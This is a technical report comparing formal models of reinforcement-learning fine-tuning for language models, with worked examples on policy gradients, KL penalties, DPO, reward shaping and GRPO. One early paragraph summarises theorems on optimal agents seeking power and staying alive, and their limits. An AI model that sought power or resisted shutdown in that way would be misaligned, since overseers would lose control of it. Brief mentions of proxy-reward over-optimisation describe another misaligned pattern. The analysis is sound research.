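# Which Formal Models of Reinforcement Learning Fit Language Model Fine-Tuning

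## What happens in fine-tuning, and what should a formal model of it get right?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and becomes more likely to take those that earned more. It was developed around games, robots and control problems. AI developers now also use it to fine-tune large language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding agents. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first use at that scale to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in ways that human raters preferred. Developers have since extended the method to mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

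Reinforcement learning algorithms were applied to language models with few changes. It is less clear how much of the theory also applies, because a network writing an answer differs in several ways from a robot learning to walk. Researchers describe fine-tuning with four formal models: a Markov decision process over tokens, a contextual bandit over whole responses, Bayesian inference, and distribution matching. These are equivalent under some conditions, but under others they lead to different conclusions about the goal of training or its outcome.

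The choice of formal model matters for AI safety because some well-known arguments in that field use theorems about reinforcement learning agents. Turner and Tadepalli summarise one theorem, which shows that in an environment the agent can observe fully, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping its options open and staying alive. They add that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and they prove a result for a wider range of decision-makers. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how far a family of these theorems bears on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A fine-tuned language model starts from a network that already writes fluent text, and its developers decide when training stops. Whether a theorem about optimal agents applies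 to such a system depends on which formal model describes the training.

### Responses and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3). Software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until an end marker comes up or the text hits a length limit. The complete string of tokens is the response, y. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

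π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives probabilities to actions. On the right-hand side of the equation, the policy gives probabilities to individual tokens, while on the left the same network gives probabilities to whole responses. Much of the disagreement among the formal models is about which side to treat as basic.

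The network can already write when reinforcement learning begins. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and then usually train it to imitate example answers. In this report, "base model" means the language model just before reinforcement learning, whether or not it has been trained to imitate example answers.

### The training loop

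*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The training algorithm takes a prompt from a dataset, samples responses to it from the current policy, and scores each one. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the high-scoring responses more probable, and repeats the process with the adjusted policy. The network gets no example answers to copy, only a numerical score for each response it generates.

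*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, describes an early run of this kind. The training set had about 144,000 math questions. For each question, the developers sampled 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens, scored them with a second network, and updated the model once before sampling again. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The number can come from a reward model, a network trained on preferences. Human or AI raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a scoring function r so that the difference between the scores predicts the raters' choice:

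P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and if the gap is large, the higher-scoring one is almost certain to be preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so preference data cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Reward can instead come from a verifier, a program that checks the response against a known answer or a test suite and usually returns 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues count a third source, a language model prompted to act as a judge, but for most theoretical purposes it is another learned scorer and raises the same issues as a reward model.

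Whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier, each response usually gets a single score, after its last token. The main exception is process reward models, which score intermediate steps of reasoning. Either way, the score is a proxy reward, a substitute for what the developers want, such as helpful answers or sound reasoning. A reward model picks up the blind spots of its raters and its training data. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

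### From scores to updates

The quantity to increase is the expected reward J = E[r(x, y)], where E denotes the average over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and here there is an obstacle, since a test suite has no derivative. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way round it. The reward of a given response does not depend on the network's parameters; only the response's probability does. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient for one prompt becomes

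∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

with the sum running over all possible responses. The right-hand side is an average under the policy, so a handful of sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of it. This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The update pushes up the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, and the scorer can be a complete black box.

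The raw estimate is noisy, and with rewards of 0 and 1, failed responses contribute nothing to it. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward r. This does not change the expected update as long as b does not depend on the particular response, because E[b ∇log π] equals b times the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1 and so has zero gradient. The difference r − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected beforehand. Responses that did worse than expected now lose probability.

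Common algorithms differ mostly in how they choose the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to one prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO to language models as an alternative that was simpler and needed less compute than the dominant method at the time.

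That method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed for general reinforcement learning and tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains an additional value network to predict the future reward from each state, so that each token of a response can have its own advantage. It also clips the update, which removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value at sampling time.

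*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response.

Yang and colleagues find that PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines. But algorithms of this kind closely resemble one another. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

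### The KL penalty

Because the reward is a proxy, pushing it as high as it will go can do damage. Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimising against a reward model with no restraint makes the text less coherent. The standard restraint is a penalty on the distance from the base model, which in this role also goes by the name of reference model. Writing π₀ for its distribution, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

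KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

KL(π ‖ π₀) is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows without limit as the policy moves probability onto responses that the reference model almost never writes. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead becomes large when the policy almost never writes responses that the reference model does write. Most authors call KL(π ‖ π₀) the reverse divergence, but Zeng and colleagues call it the forward one, so the formula identifies the divergence more reliably than the name.

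The penalised objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Implementations of PPO and RLOO usually subtract the penalty from the reward itself, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Not every run has one. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the shift towards verifiers, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off altogether. Any formal model that relies on the penalty therefore needs a separate account of those runs.

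### Decision processes and bandits

Two of the four candidate models are special cases of frameworks that long predate language models. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent acting in a sequence of situations. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the finite version: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a horizon (the number of steps before the episode ends). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the total reward over the episode, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

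Lambert illustrates an MDP with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the transition is how the room warms and cools, which the thermostat influences but does not control. Actions in an MDP affect which states come next as well as the immediate reward, so a good policy may accept a poor reward now to reach a better state later.

In a contextual bandit, a context arrives from a fixed distribution, the agent picks one action and receives a reward for it, and the round ends. The action has no influence on the next context. A website choosing which headline to show each visitor is an example, provided the choice doesn't affect who visits next. Formally, this is an MDP with a horizon of one step. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the literature still calls actions arms.

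### The four candidates

In the token-level MDP, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the transition appends the chosen token. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the transitions deterministic, so all the randomness is in the policy. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the transitions stop being deterministic once users or tools reply along the way.

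In the contextual bandit, the prompt is the context, the whole response is a single action, and one reward follows. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this model because only a completed response receives a score. Samineni and colleagues argue that even the token-level MDP, as developers usually set it up, reduces to a bandit.

Bayesian inference offers another way to describe fine-tuning. The base model is a prior distribution over responses, and the reward serves as evidence about which responses are good. The fine-tuned model approximates the posterior, a tilted distribution in which high-reward responses are more likely than under the prior. The KL coefficient sets how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior.

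Distribution matching treats training as bringing the policy closer to a target distribution over responses, which the reward helps define. A complete description must specify the target and how to measure the gap between it and the policy, including the direction of the KL divergence.

### Four tests of fit

A formal model of fine-tuning can serve one purpose well and another badly, so it is probably a mistake to ask which of these models is the true one. Four purposes come up often, and each gives a way to test the models.

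A formal model should describe the policy as maximising the same quantity that the training code tries to maximise. For example, an MDP with a discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward at the end of a long response worth less than the same reward at the end of a short one. Language model training usually sets γ to 1, so the discounted model describes a preference for brevity that the training objective doesn't contain.

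A formal model should also predict which probabilities will change after a given batch of scored responses, and by how much. The objective alone does not determine this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all of the sampled responses succeed or nearly all fail. RLOO does not add this weight, so the two algorithms can update the model differently from the same scores.

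A formal model should also predict the end point, the distribution that training would reach if it ran long enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, KL-penalised training converges on every training prompt to a specific reweighting of the base model's distribution. Real runs use a limited number of samples and steps, so a formal model might state the objective correctly and still be wrong about the policy that developers get.

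The last test is whether theorems cited in arguments about language models, such as results about MDPs, transfer to fine-tuning under the formal model. A theorem transfers if its premises hold for fine-tuning as the model describes it and its conclusion is still of interest. If the theorem is about optimal policies, a model that states the right objective is not enough, because the trained network may be far from the optimum. The second condition is needed because premises can hold in a way that leaves the conclusion nearly empty.

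### A four-response example

A toy case makes the four models easier to compare because it is small enough to compute every quantity by hand. It has one prompt and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long.

| Response | Base model's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 |
| AB | 0.40 | 1 |
| BA | 0.18 | 0 |
| BB | 0.02 | 2 |

The base model writes the best response, BB, only 2% of the time and the second-best, AB, 40% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.40 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.44.

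## What follows if each token is an action?

The token-level MDP treats a response as a series of decisions. In the four-response example, the model picks A or B, then picks again with the first letter already in place. Splitting the response this way lets us ask what a partial response is worth, which we can't do if the whole response is one action.

### A tree with known branches

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) specifies how an episode of this MDP ends and which tokens receive a reward. The end marker leads to an absorbing state, where nothing further happens and there is no reward. The last token's reward is R(x, y), the score of the complete response, and every other token's reward is zero. Without a discount, the token rewards of an episode add up to R(x, y), so the MDP has the same objective as the training code.

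Three standard functions follow from the definition. The value V(s) is the expected reward from state s onward under the current policy, Q(s, a) is the same expectation after taking action a in s, and the advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). For the base model in the example, the value is 0.44 at the prompt, 0.5 after A and 0.2 after B. The best response starts with B, but choosing B first has an advantage of −0.24 because the base model rarely follows it with a second B.

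This MDP is unusual for reinforcement learning because its transitions are known in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) compares language model training with Atari games, StarCraft and robotics, where the agent has to learn by trial how the environment will respond. Board games are the closest match, with known rules and rare rewards. But the rules of a board game define winning, while developers usually have to construct a language model's reward from data.

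The state also records every past action. In Go, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a program can treat them as one. In the token-level MDP, two texts that differ by a comma never lead to the same state. Exactly one path leads to each state, so the states form a tree with the prompt at its root, and no state can occur twice in an episode. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token texts. Training visits almost none of them, so the network has to generalise from the states it visits to the rest.

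The states that come up depend on the policy. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) centers on the point that an update changes both the next-token probabilities after a given text and which texts the model will have to continue. Raising the probability of a number after sound reasoning is a different update from raising the probability of the same number after inconsistent reasoning.

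### Values under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is fairly easy to add to the tree. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio to the base model is a sum over tokens, and each token's share of the penalty is β log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]. Working backwards from the finished responses, whose value is zero, then gives the best policy.

Suppose the values of all the texts one token longer than s are already available, and write Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). The policy at s has to choose token probabilities p(a) that maximise

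Σ p(a) [Q(s, a) − β log(p(a) / π₀(a | s))]

Now define

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

π\*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Substituting these into the sum turns it into V(s) − β KL(p ‖ π\*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = π\*, so π\* maximizes the sum, and the maximum is V(s). These are the soft Bellman equations. "Soft" refers to the log of a sum of exponentials, which is a smoothed maximum. As β shrinks towards zero, V(s) approaches the value of the best available token, and as β grows, it approaches the average value under the base model.

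In the example, with β = 1, the soft value is log(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e¹) = 0.620 after A and log(0.9 · e⁰ + 0.1 · e²) = 0.494 after B. One step earlier, at the prompt, it is log(0.8 · e^0.620 + 0.2 · e^0.494) = 0.596. The probability of starting with A is therefore 0.8 · e^(0.620 − 0.596) = 0.819.

| Text so far | Next token | Base model's probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
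| (prompt) | A | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.024 |
| (prompt) | B | 0.20 | 0.181 | −0.102 |
| A | A | 0.50 | 0.269 | −0.620 |
| A | B | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | A | 0.90 | 0.549 | −0.494 |
| B | B | 0.10 | 0.451 | 1.506 |

The optimum makes a second B far more likely after a first B, but it opens with B slightly less often than the base model does. The second result depends on β. The two openings have equal soft values at β = 1/log 4, or about 0.72, and below that the optimum opens with B more often than the base model does.

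### The log-ratio as an advantage

Taking logarithms in the equation for π\* gives

β log[π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage, with soft values in place of ordinary ones. So if training has reached the optimum, comparing a token's probabilities under the trained model and its reference gives the token's advantage, without training a value network.

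Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this result to reinterpret Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. Adding up the equation along a response makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

β log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = R(x, y) − V(x)

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(x), so the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards. DPO puts that difference into the preference formula σ and adjusts the network until it predicts the raters' choices. The original derivation treated the whole response as one action, but Rafailov and colleagues obtained the same loss from the token-level MDP.

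Rafailov and colleagues then looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer was offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and "management position", then computed the log-ratio of every token. The wrong tokens stood out with low scores while the others barely changed, even though the raters had compared only complete summaries. It is a nice demonstration, but it rests on a few hand-picked examples, and the researchers call it qualitative.

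Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true of any network, even an untrained one, because we can define the reward of each token as the policy's own log-ratio for that token. Every soft value is then zero, and the policy is exactly optimal. The result is informative about a real training run only if the policy is close to optimal for the reward that the developers actually used.

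The log-ratio helps explain why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. The average of β log(π / π₀) over responses from the reference model is −β KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy has moved. Many developers first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses. If it has learned to reproduce them, their log-probabilities must then fall on average, even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens.

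### Token rewards that leave the optimum alone

Giving the whole reward at the last token is a convention, and a developer could give some of it earlier. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that such a change preserves the optimal policy if it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further knowledge of the MDP.

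With γ = 1, these additions cancel along a response until only Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) remains. Set Φ to zero for finished responses, and every response to a given prompt has its total shifted by the same amount. The KL-penalised optimum is unaffected too, since it depends only on differences between totals. (Multiplying the rewards is no longer harmless here: doubling them has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.)

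In most MDPs, potential-based changes are a narrow class, but in a tree they include every change that preserves the differences between responses' total rewards. To see why, take two sets of token rewards whose totals differ by the same constant on every response to a prompt. Define the potential of a partial text as the sum of the differences between the two sets of token rewards along the path from the prompt to that text. Only one path leads to each partial text, so the potential is well defined. It equals the same constant on every finished response, and subtracting that constant everywhere makes it zero there. For a given prompt, a developer may therefore move reward between tokens in any way that preserves the differences between totals.

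Preferences between complete responses therefore cannot fully determine the token rewards. The example has six token rewards, one for each row of the table above, but comparing complete responses can establish only three independent differences. The reward for opening with B could be 100 or −100, as long as the rewards for the second token offset it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general version for discounted MDPs. Even with unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, and raters who follow the σ formula exactly, the data determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on transitions that can never occur. Knowing each trajectory's exact score would determine little more than the constant.

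Language model raters reveal slightly less than that, because they normally compare two responses to one prompt. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, which fixes the constants for those states relative to one another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in episodes of finite length, the behaviour of an entropy-regularised optimal policy also determines the reward only up to shaping. Comparing fragments would reveal more: Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters can compare pieces of trajectories of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the reward is fully determined wherever transitions are possible. Such a study would be hard to run, because people would have to judge whether one word is better than no word without considering what comes next.

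The log-ratio r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) is a shaped reward with V as the potential. Of all the token rewards that fit the preferences equally well, DPO learns the one that gives each token its soft advantage. A low score on "$250,000" in the coloured Reddit summaries therefore means that the expected outcome drops at that token. It is not evidence that the raters objected to that token in particular. In the example, the first letter of BB gets −0.102, even though BB is impossible without it.

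Shaping also gives a way to design process rewards, the scores for intermediate steps. Suppose a developer adds a reward of 0.1 for every reasoning step that looks sound. These rewards don't cancel out, so the optimum shifts towards responses with more steps. Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" in earlier reward designs to additions like this, which are not based on a potential. Rewarding the change in an estimated chance of success avoids the problem, because a response that gains 0.3 by looking promising loses it again if the final answer is wrong.

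A potential-based process reward can speed up learning but does not change which policies are optimal. From any state s onward, the shaped rewards sum to the original rewards minus Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline that varies from token to token. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that learn Q-values, shaping by Φ produces the same updates as using Φ as the initial Q-value estimate.

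### Exploration when transitions are deterministic

Everything so far concerns the optimum, but training may not reach it, because it can only learn from responses that have been sampled and scored. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) give an example with two possible actions. They consider Online DPO, which in each round samples a pair of responses from the current policy, collects a preference and retrains. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference model that almost never takes the better action. With constant probability, every policy then stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable penalised objective for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 11 rounds at β = 0.04 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

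Their remedy applies to what they call a deterministic contextual MDP, in which the starting state is random and all later transitions are deterministic, though the algorithm needn't know them in advance. The token-level MDP is a special case. Determinism makes the equation β log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = R(x, y) − V(x) hold for each individual response. If the next state s′ were partly random, V(s′) would vary with it, but the log-ratio would not, because it depends only on the state and the chosen action. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO objective is unsuitable for random transitions without further changes.

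The algorithm, XPO, makes a small change to Online DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and it adds a loss term that lowers the log-probability of the reference model's responses. By the equation, a lower log-ratio on a response whose reward is fixed implies a higher V(x). The extra term therefore favours policies that imply a high achievable value, which shifts sampling towards untried responses. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, tends to require intractable computations in general MDPs, but here it takes one line of code.

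Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum grows roughly as

C · log|Π| / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors and others that depend on the range of rewards, some of them exponentially. |Π| is the number of policies in the class being searched, which must include the optimum. C is the class's coverability: pick the single sampling distribution that best covers all the policies at once, and C is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for any response exceeds that distribution's. The reference model doesn't come into it. In the two-action example C is at most 2, because a fair coin covers both actions, so XPO avoids the exponential wait.

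The guarantee limits the number of labelled comparisons but not the computation, and the minimisation inside each round is non-convex. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) discusses a later lower bound by Foster and colleagues (2025) on the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model. This bound is on the order of the smaller of exp(R_max / β), where R_max bounds the reward, and the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response over the reference model. Both are very large when β is small and the reference model rarely writes the best responses, so finding the responses to label can be infeasible even if few labels are enough.

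In a modest experiment in the XPO paper, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with and without the extra term. With the term, the model scored 29.4 instead of 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 instead of 24.9 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. The researchers warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can move these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the differences could be noise.

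### What the model adds and what it leaves idle

The token-level MDP mainly adds a value for every partial response. PPO trains a value network to estimate this value, and process reward models can be built around it. Han and Hu point out that it is often hard to estimate because doing so requires learning a function over all possible prefixes, a problem GRPO avoids by not using a value network.

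Values are also useful after training, for search during generation: a program can explore several continuations, estimate the value of each and keep the best. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes decoding this way. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum, searching for the continuation with the highest total of reward, penalty and future value is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the trained model. They tried this on 256 held-out Reddit posts with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, called beams, at each step. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which is a common sign of over-optimizing a proxy reward.

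The same equation explains a method for steering a large model with a small one. Engineers fine-tune the small model, take the log-ratio of its tuned to untuned probabilities for each token, and use that to reweight the large model's next-token probabilities. On the token-level reading, this applies the small model's advantages to the large model.

Other parts of the MDP framework go unused. There are no dynamics to learn, because the only transition rule is to append a token, and no state can be reached by two different routes, so methods that benefit from such overlap gain nothing from it. Yuan and Xie argue that this lack of shared states hurts learning. They illustrate it with a combination lock that has ten positions, two buttons and a full reset after any wrong press. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. One given only the history of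 presses still hadn't opened the lock after 800,000, because the same position kept appearing under different histories.

Yuan and Xie found a similar pattern when they used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train two versions of a language model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles. One version worked from its accumulated history, while the other received the current state of the puzzle after each action. Accuracy was higher with the current state, at 97.1% compared with 92.3% on Sudoku, 76.1% compared with 2.5% on Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes), and 75.0% compared with 0.2% on Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). A board position is an unusually clean summary of everything that matters. Yuan and Xie suggest that a snapshot of a codebase or a list of proved lemmas could serve the same purpose, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for an essay.

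## What follows if the whole response is one action?

The contextual bandit treats a complete response as one action, so it has no intermediate states. In the four-response example, the model makes a single choice among four arms (AA, AB, BA and BB) instead of picking one letter and then another.

Machine translation researchers used this model before chat assistants existed. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes translation systems that learned from sparse, noisy user feedback and treated a whole translated sentence as one action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the model appeals for language models mainly because the dynamics are deterministic, so they don't need to be explored. Ahmadian and colleagues also used the deterministic dynamics to defend RLOO. They argued that if only the finished response earns a reward, the MDP reduces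 to a start state and an end state.

Any deterministic decision process with a known start can be treated as a bandit in this way, with each complete sequence of actions as one arm. In a maze without chance events, a robot could choose its whole route at the entrance and do as well as one that decides at every junction. For responses of 1,000 tokens, however, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ arms, so no algorithm can keep a separate estimate for each. A language model can still choose among them because it builds the response token by token.

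### The same gradient at both levels

Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum. Writing sₜ for the text before token t, the REINFORCE gradient for one prompt becomes

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇log π(y | x)] = E[Σₜ (r − b) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

Treating the response as one action gives each of its tokens the same weight, r − b, whereas the token-level MDP weights token t by its own advantage, Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ).

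These two gradients are equal in expectation. If we fix the text up to and including token t and average over everything the model might write next, the reward r averages to Q(sₜ, yₜ), so the average weight is Q(sₜ, yₜ) − b. This differs from the advantage by V(sₜ) − b, which depends only on the text before token t, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update.

In the example without a KL penalty, let b be the base model's mean reward, 0.44.

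| Sampled response | Bandit weight on both tokens | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.44 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| AB | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| BA | −0.44 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| BB | 1.56 | −0.24 | 1.80 |

When the model samples BB, the bandit update credits the opening B with 1.56, although opening with B is a poor move for this policy. But the model follows an opening B with A nine times out of ten, and each of those samples credits the opening B with −0.44. The average credit is 0.9 × (−0.44) + 0.1 × 1.56 = −0.24, which is the token-level advantage.

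The two models share an objective but differ in how noisy their estimates are. The bandit weight on an opening B has a standard deviation of 0.6 around its mean of −0.24, so it takes about six samples that start with B, or roughly 30 samples overall, for the standard error to fall to the size of the mean. A perfect value function would give −0.24 every time, but a real one has to be learned and has errors of its own.

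*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the equality to tokens whose true rewards cannot be observed. The response-level estimate remains unbiased as long as the response's score is the sum of those rewards, because rewards earned before token t depend only on text already written and so also act as a baseline. This result partly resolves what Rafailov and colleagues call an interesting contradiction, that developers fit the reward as if the problem were a bandit and then optimise token by token.

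### When the samples are out of date

The equality assumes that the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. Developers often split a large batch into several updates, so the later updates use responses from an older policy. The software that generates responses may also compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does.

The exact correction in the bandit model multiplies each response's reward by its current probability divided by its probability at sampling. That ratio is a product over tokens, and it can get out of hand. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the response becomes about 21,000 times more probable. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, analyse the usual alternative, which corrects each token by its own ratio. If a token's ratio is 1 + δₜ, then

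Π (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σ δₜ

so the token-level loss is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. In the 1,000-token case the right-hand side is 11, so the approximation is only good when the two policies are very close.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 4,096 math problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient was the most stable method, provided it corrected for the software mismatch. Without that correction, training soon collapsed. With several updates per batch, stable training also required clipping and a procedure that kept the choice of active parameters fixed. The staleness of the samples therefore matters for predicting an update, and the bare bandit model doesn't specify it.

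### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues use the bandit model to argue that GRPO, as developers usually apply it, is close to a form of supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the underlying MDP "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus".

The argument rests on two structural assumptions. First, a state is only a record of past actions. Second, the reward arrives at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over the tokens. Under these assumptions, generating tokens constructs a bandit arm, which is the whole response, and the environment does not react along the way.

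The supervised method in the comparison is filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. It samples responses from the current model, labels them with a verifier, and discards any prompt whose samples all pass or all fail. The usual version then trains the model to imitate only the remaining correct responses. Samineni and colleagues add a version that also makes the incorrect ones less likely.

To get from GRPO to this method, start with the GRPO objective for a group of G responses:

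(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β · (KL penalty)

Here |yᵢ| is the length of response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, ε sets the clipping range, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability at sampling. Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty, then assume that every ratio lies inside the clipping range, which leaves ρᵢₜ Aᵢ. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct responses to a prompt have the same advantage A⁺ and all incorrect ones have the same advantage A⁻. The objective splits into

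(1/G) [A⁺ Σ(correct) (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ + A⁻ Σ(incorrect) (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ]

Its gradient raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in incorrect ones. If a fraction p of the group is correct, correct responses get weight A⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) and incorrect ones get A⁻ = −√(p/(1 − p)). With one correct response out of five, the weights are 2 and −0.5. The filtered method uses fixed weights of 0.5 and −0.5 instead.

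Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Each method sampled five responses of at most 1,024 tokens per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for two small Qwen2.5 models.

| Training method | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
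| None (base model) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Filtered, correct only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, incorrect only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

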